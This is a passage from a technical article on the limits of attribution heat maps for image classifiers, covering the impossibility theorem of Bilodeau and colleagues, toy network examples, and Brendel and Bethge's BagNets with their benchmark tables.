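| A | $x/2$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | rises |
| B | $x$ up to 0.6, then $1.2 - x$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | falls |
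| C | $0.4 - x/6$ up to 0.6, then $x/2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | rises |

A and B have the same positive attribution but respond in opposite directions, so a positive attribution doesn't imply that brightening the pixel raises the output. C has an attribution of zero but behaves identically to A near 0.8, so a zero attribution doesn't imply that the output doesn't depend on the pixel. The example extends to whole images because linearity lets us add functions of the other pixels without changing this pixel's attribution.

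The theorem also assumes that, for any behaviour near the image, the class of models includes some that continue it further away in straight pieces, as B and C do. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of such pieces. At least some of the baselines must also lie outside the range of changes considered.

Now consider any rule that looks only at the attributions and decides between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity is its probability of a correct answer on the worst model of one kind, and its specificity is the same for the other kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

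$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and a rule that always answers "rising" scores 1 and 0. No rule based on a complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better than these.

### How much the theorem covers

A guarantee has to hold even for the worst model, but training might rarely produce anything like network B. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the data or the training could make the methods work better in practice, so they also looked at how the methods perform on average. In one simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at $x = 1$ had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for a certain range of baselines.

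Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to guessing. The last three sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as measurements of wines. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for such tables are simpler.

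These experiments are weaker evidence against heat maps than they appear. People usually ask about a region, such as a tag, a lesion or a head, and seldom ask what would happen if one pixel became 10% brighter. A map can be informative about a region even if it is useless for a single pixel. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments don't test groups.

Several cases fall outside the theorem. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the plain gradient gives exactly the right answer, 0.5 for A and −1 for B, while complete and linear methods can still fail. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, because occlusion isn't complete. It also doesn't cover a change that takes a feature all the way to a single baseline, as when we remove a whole stripe. EITHER and BOTH cover that case, at least for Integrated Gradients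 and Shapley values.

### When location is enough

Heat maps are tools for locating evidence, and they aren't faulty for doing only that, but even the location depends on how the network combines its evidence. In EITHER, Integrated Gradients gives the left patch 0.5 and occlusion gives it 0. Each number is correct for what its method measures, so anyone who wants a location still has to choose what counts as using a patch.

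Using several maps together helps more. Occlusion gives (0, 0) for EITHER and (1, 1) for BOTH, so an occlusion map separates the two networks that Integrated Gradients can't. With three patches, however, even several maps can fail. Let one network need any one of three stripes and another need at least two:

$$\mathrm{ONE} = \min(x_1 + x_2 + x_3,\ 1), \qquad \mathrm{TWO} = \min\big(\max(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

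| With three full stripes | ONE | TWO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Occlusion of one patch | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Shapley values | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Output after hiding two patches | 1 | 0 |

The difference appears only when two patches are hidden at once. An image divided into 64 regions has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and the network may depend on still larger combinations. Testing them all soon becomes impossible, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

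This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They advise users to state the exact question and then run the network repeatedly to answer it. Suppose that we want to detect whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ as one pixel varies over a range $\delta$, and that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the pixel. A test with $n$ random values of the pixel then never raises a false alarm, and it detects the change with a probability of at least

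$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, and a similar test for ten pixels together takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Real networks can be much steeper than $L = 1$, which requires even more runs.

Location can be enough to reject a network if the evidence is in the wrong place, but it is not enough to approve one. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network, described by Zech and colleagues in 2018, that used the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine. A hospital would want to know this however the network combined the word with evidence from the lungs. Rudin thinks even a separate explanation method would have exposed the problem.

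### Networks that add up small patches

Another option is to restrict the network so that a map of locations does describe how the evidence combines. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this with BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. A unit in the last feature maps then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to the version. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into evidence for every class, and averaging this evidence over all patches gives the class scores.

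This is the same calculation as in class activation mapping, but the small receptive fields tie each value to the pixels around it. Changes to the image that are far enough apart also have independent effects. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ are changes separated by more than the width of a patch, then

$$S_c(x) - S_c\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[S_c(x) - S_c(x + \delta_i)\big].$$

A BagNet therefore can't compute EITHER or BOTH for two distant stripes. If its score is 0 without stripes and 1 with both, and the stripes have equal effects, then one stripe alone must score 0.5. The heat map assigns 0.5 to each stripe, which correctly predicts how much the score falls when one is removed. One odd consequence of this restriction is that five loose wheels would count as more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

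BagNets are surprisingly accurate. With 33-pixel patches, the correct ImageNet class was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. The patches with the most evidence also show that the network uses shortcuts. It often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because many training photographs show someone holding up the catch.

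The map doesn't show what happens inside a patch, where a deep network computes 2,048 features. The claim that the fingers matter is a human interpretation of the example patches. We also can't assume that ordinary networks add up evidence in the same way. Brendel and Bethge tested this by hiding patches separately and together. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart had little effect on each other's contribution, but the effect was larger in deeper and more accurate networks.

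A further experiment applied the BagNets' maps to other networks. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels and recorded the average probability that remained for the leading class. Lower is better:

| Network tested | Its own Integrated Gradients map | Its own DeepLIFT map | Map from the 17-pixel BagNet | Map from the 33-pixel BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
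| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

<br>
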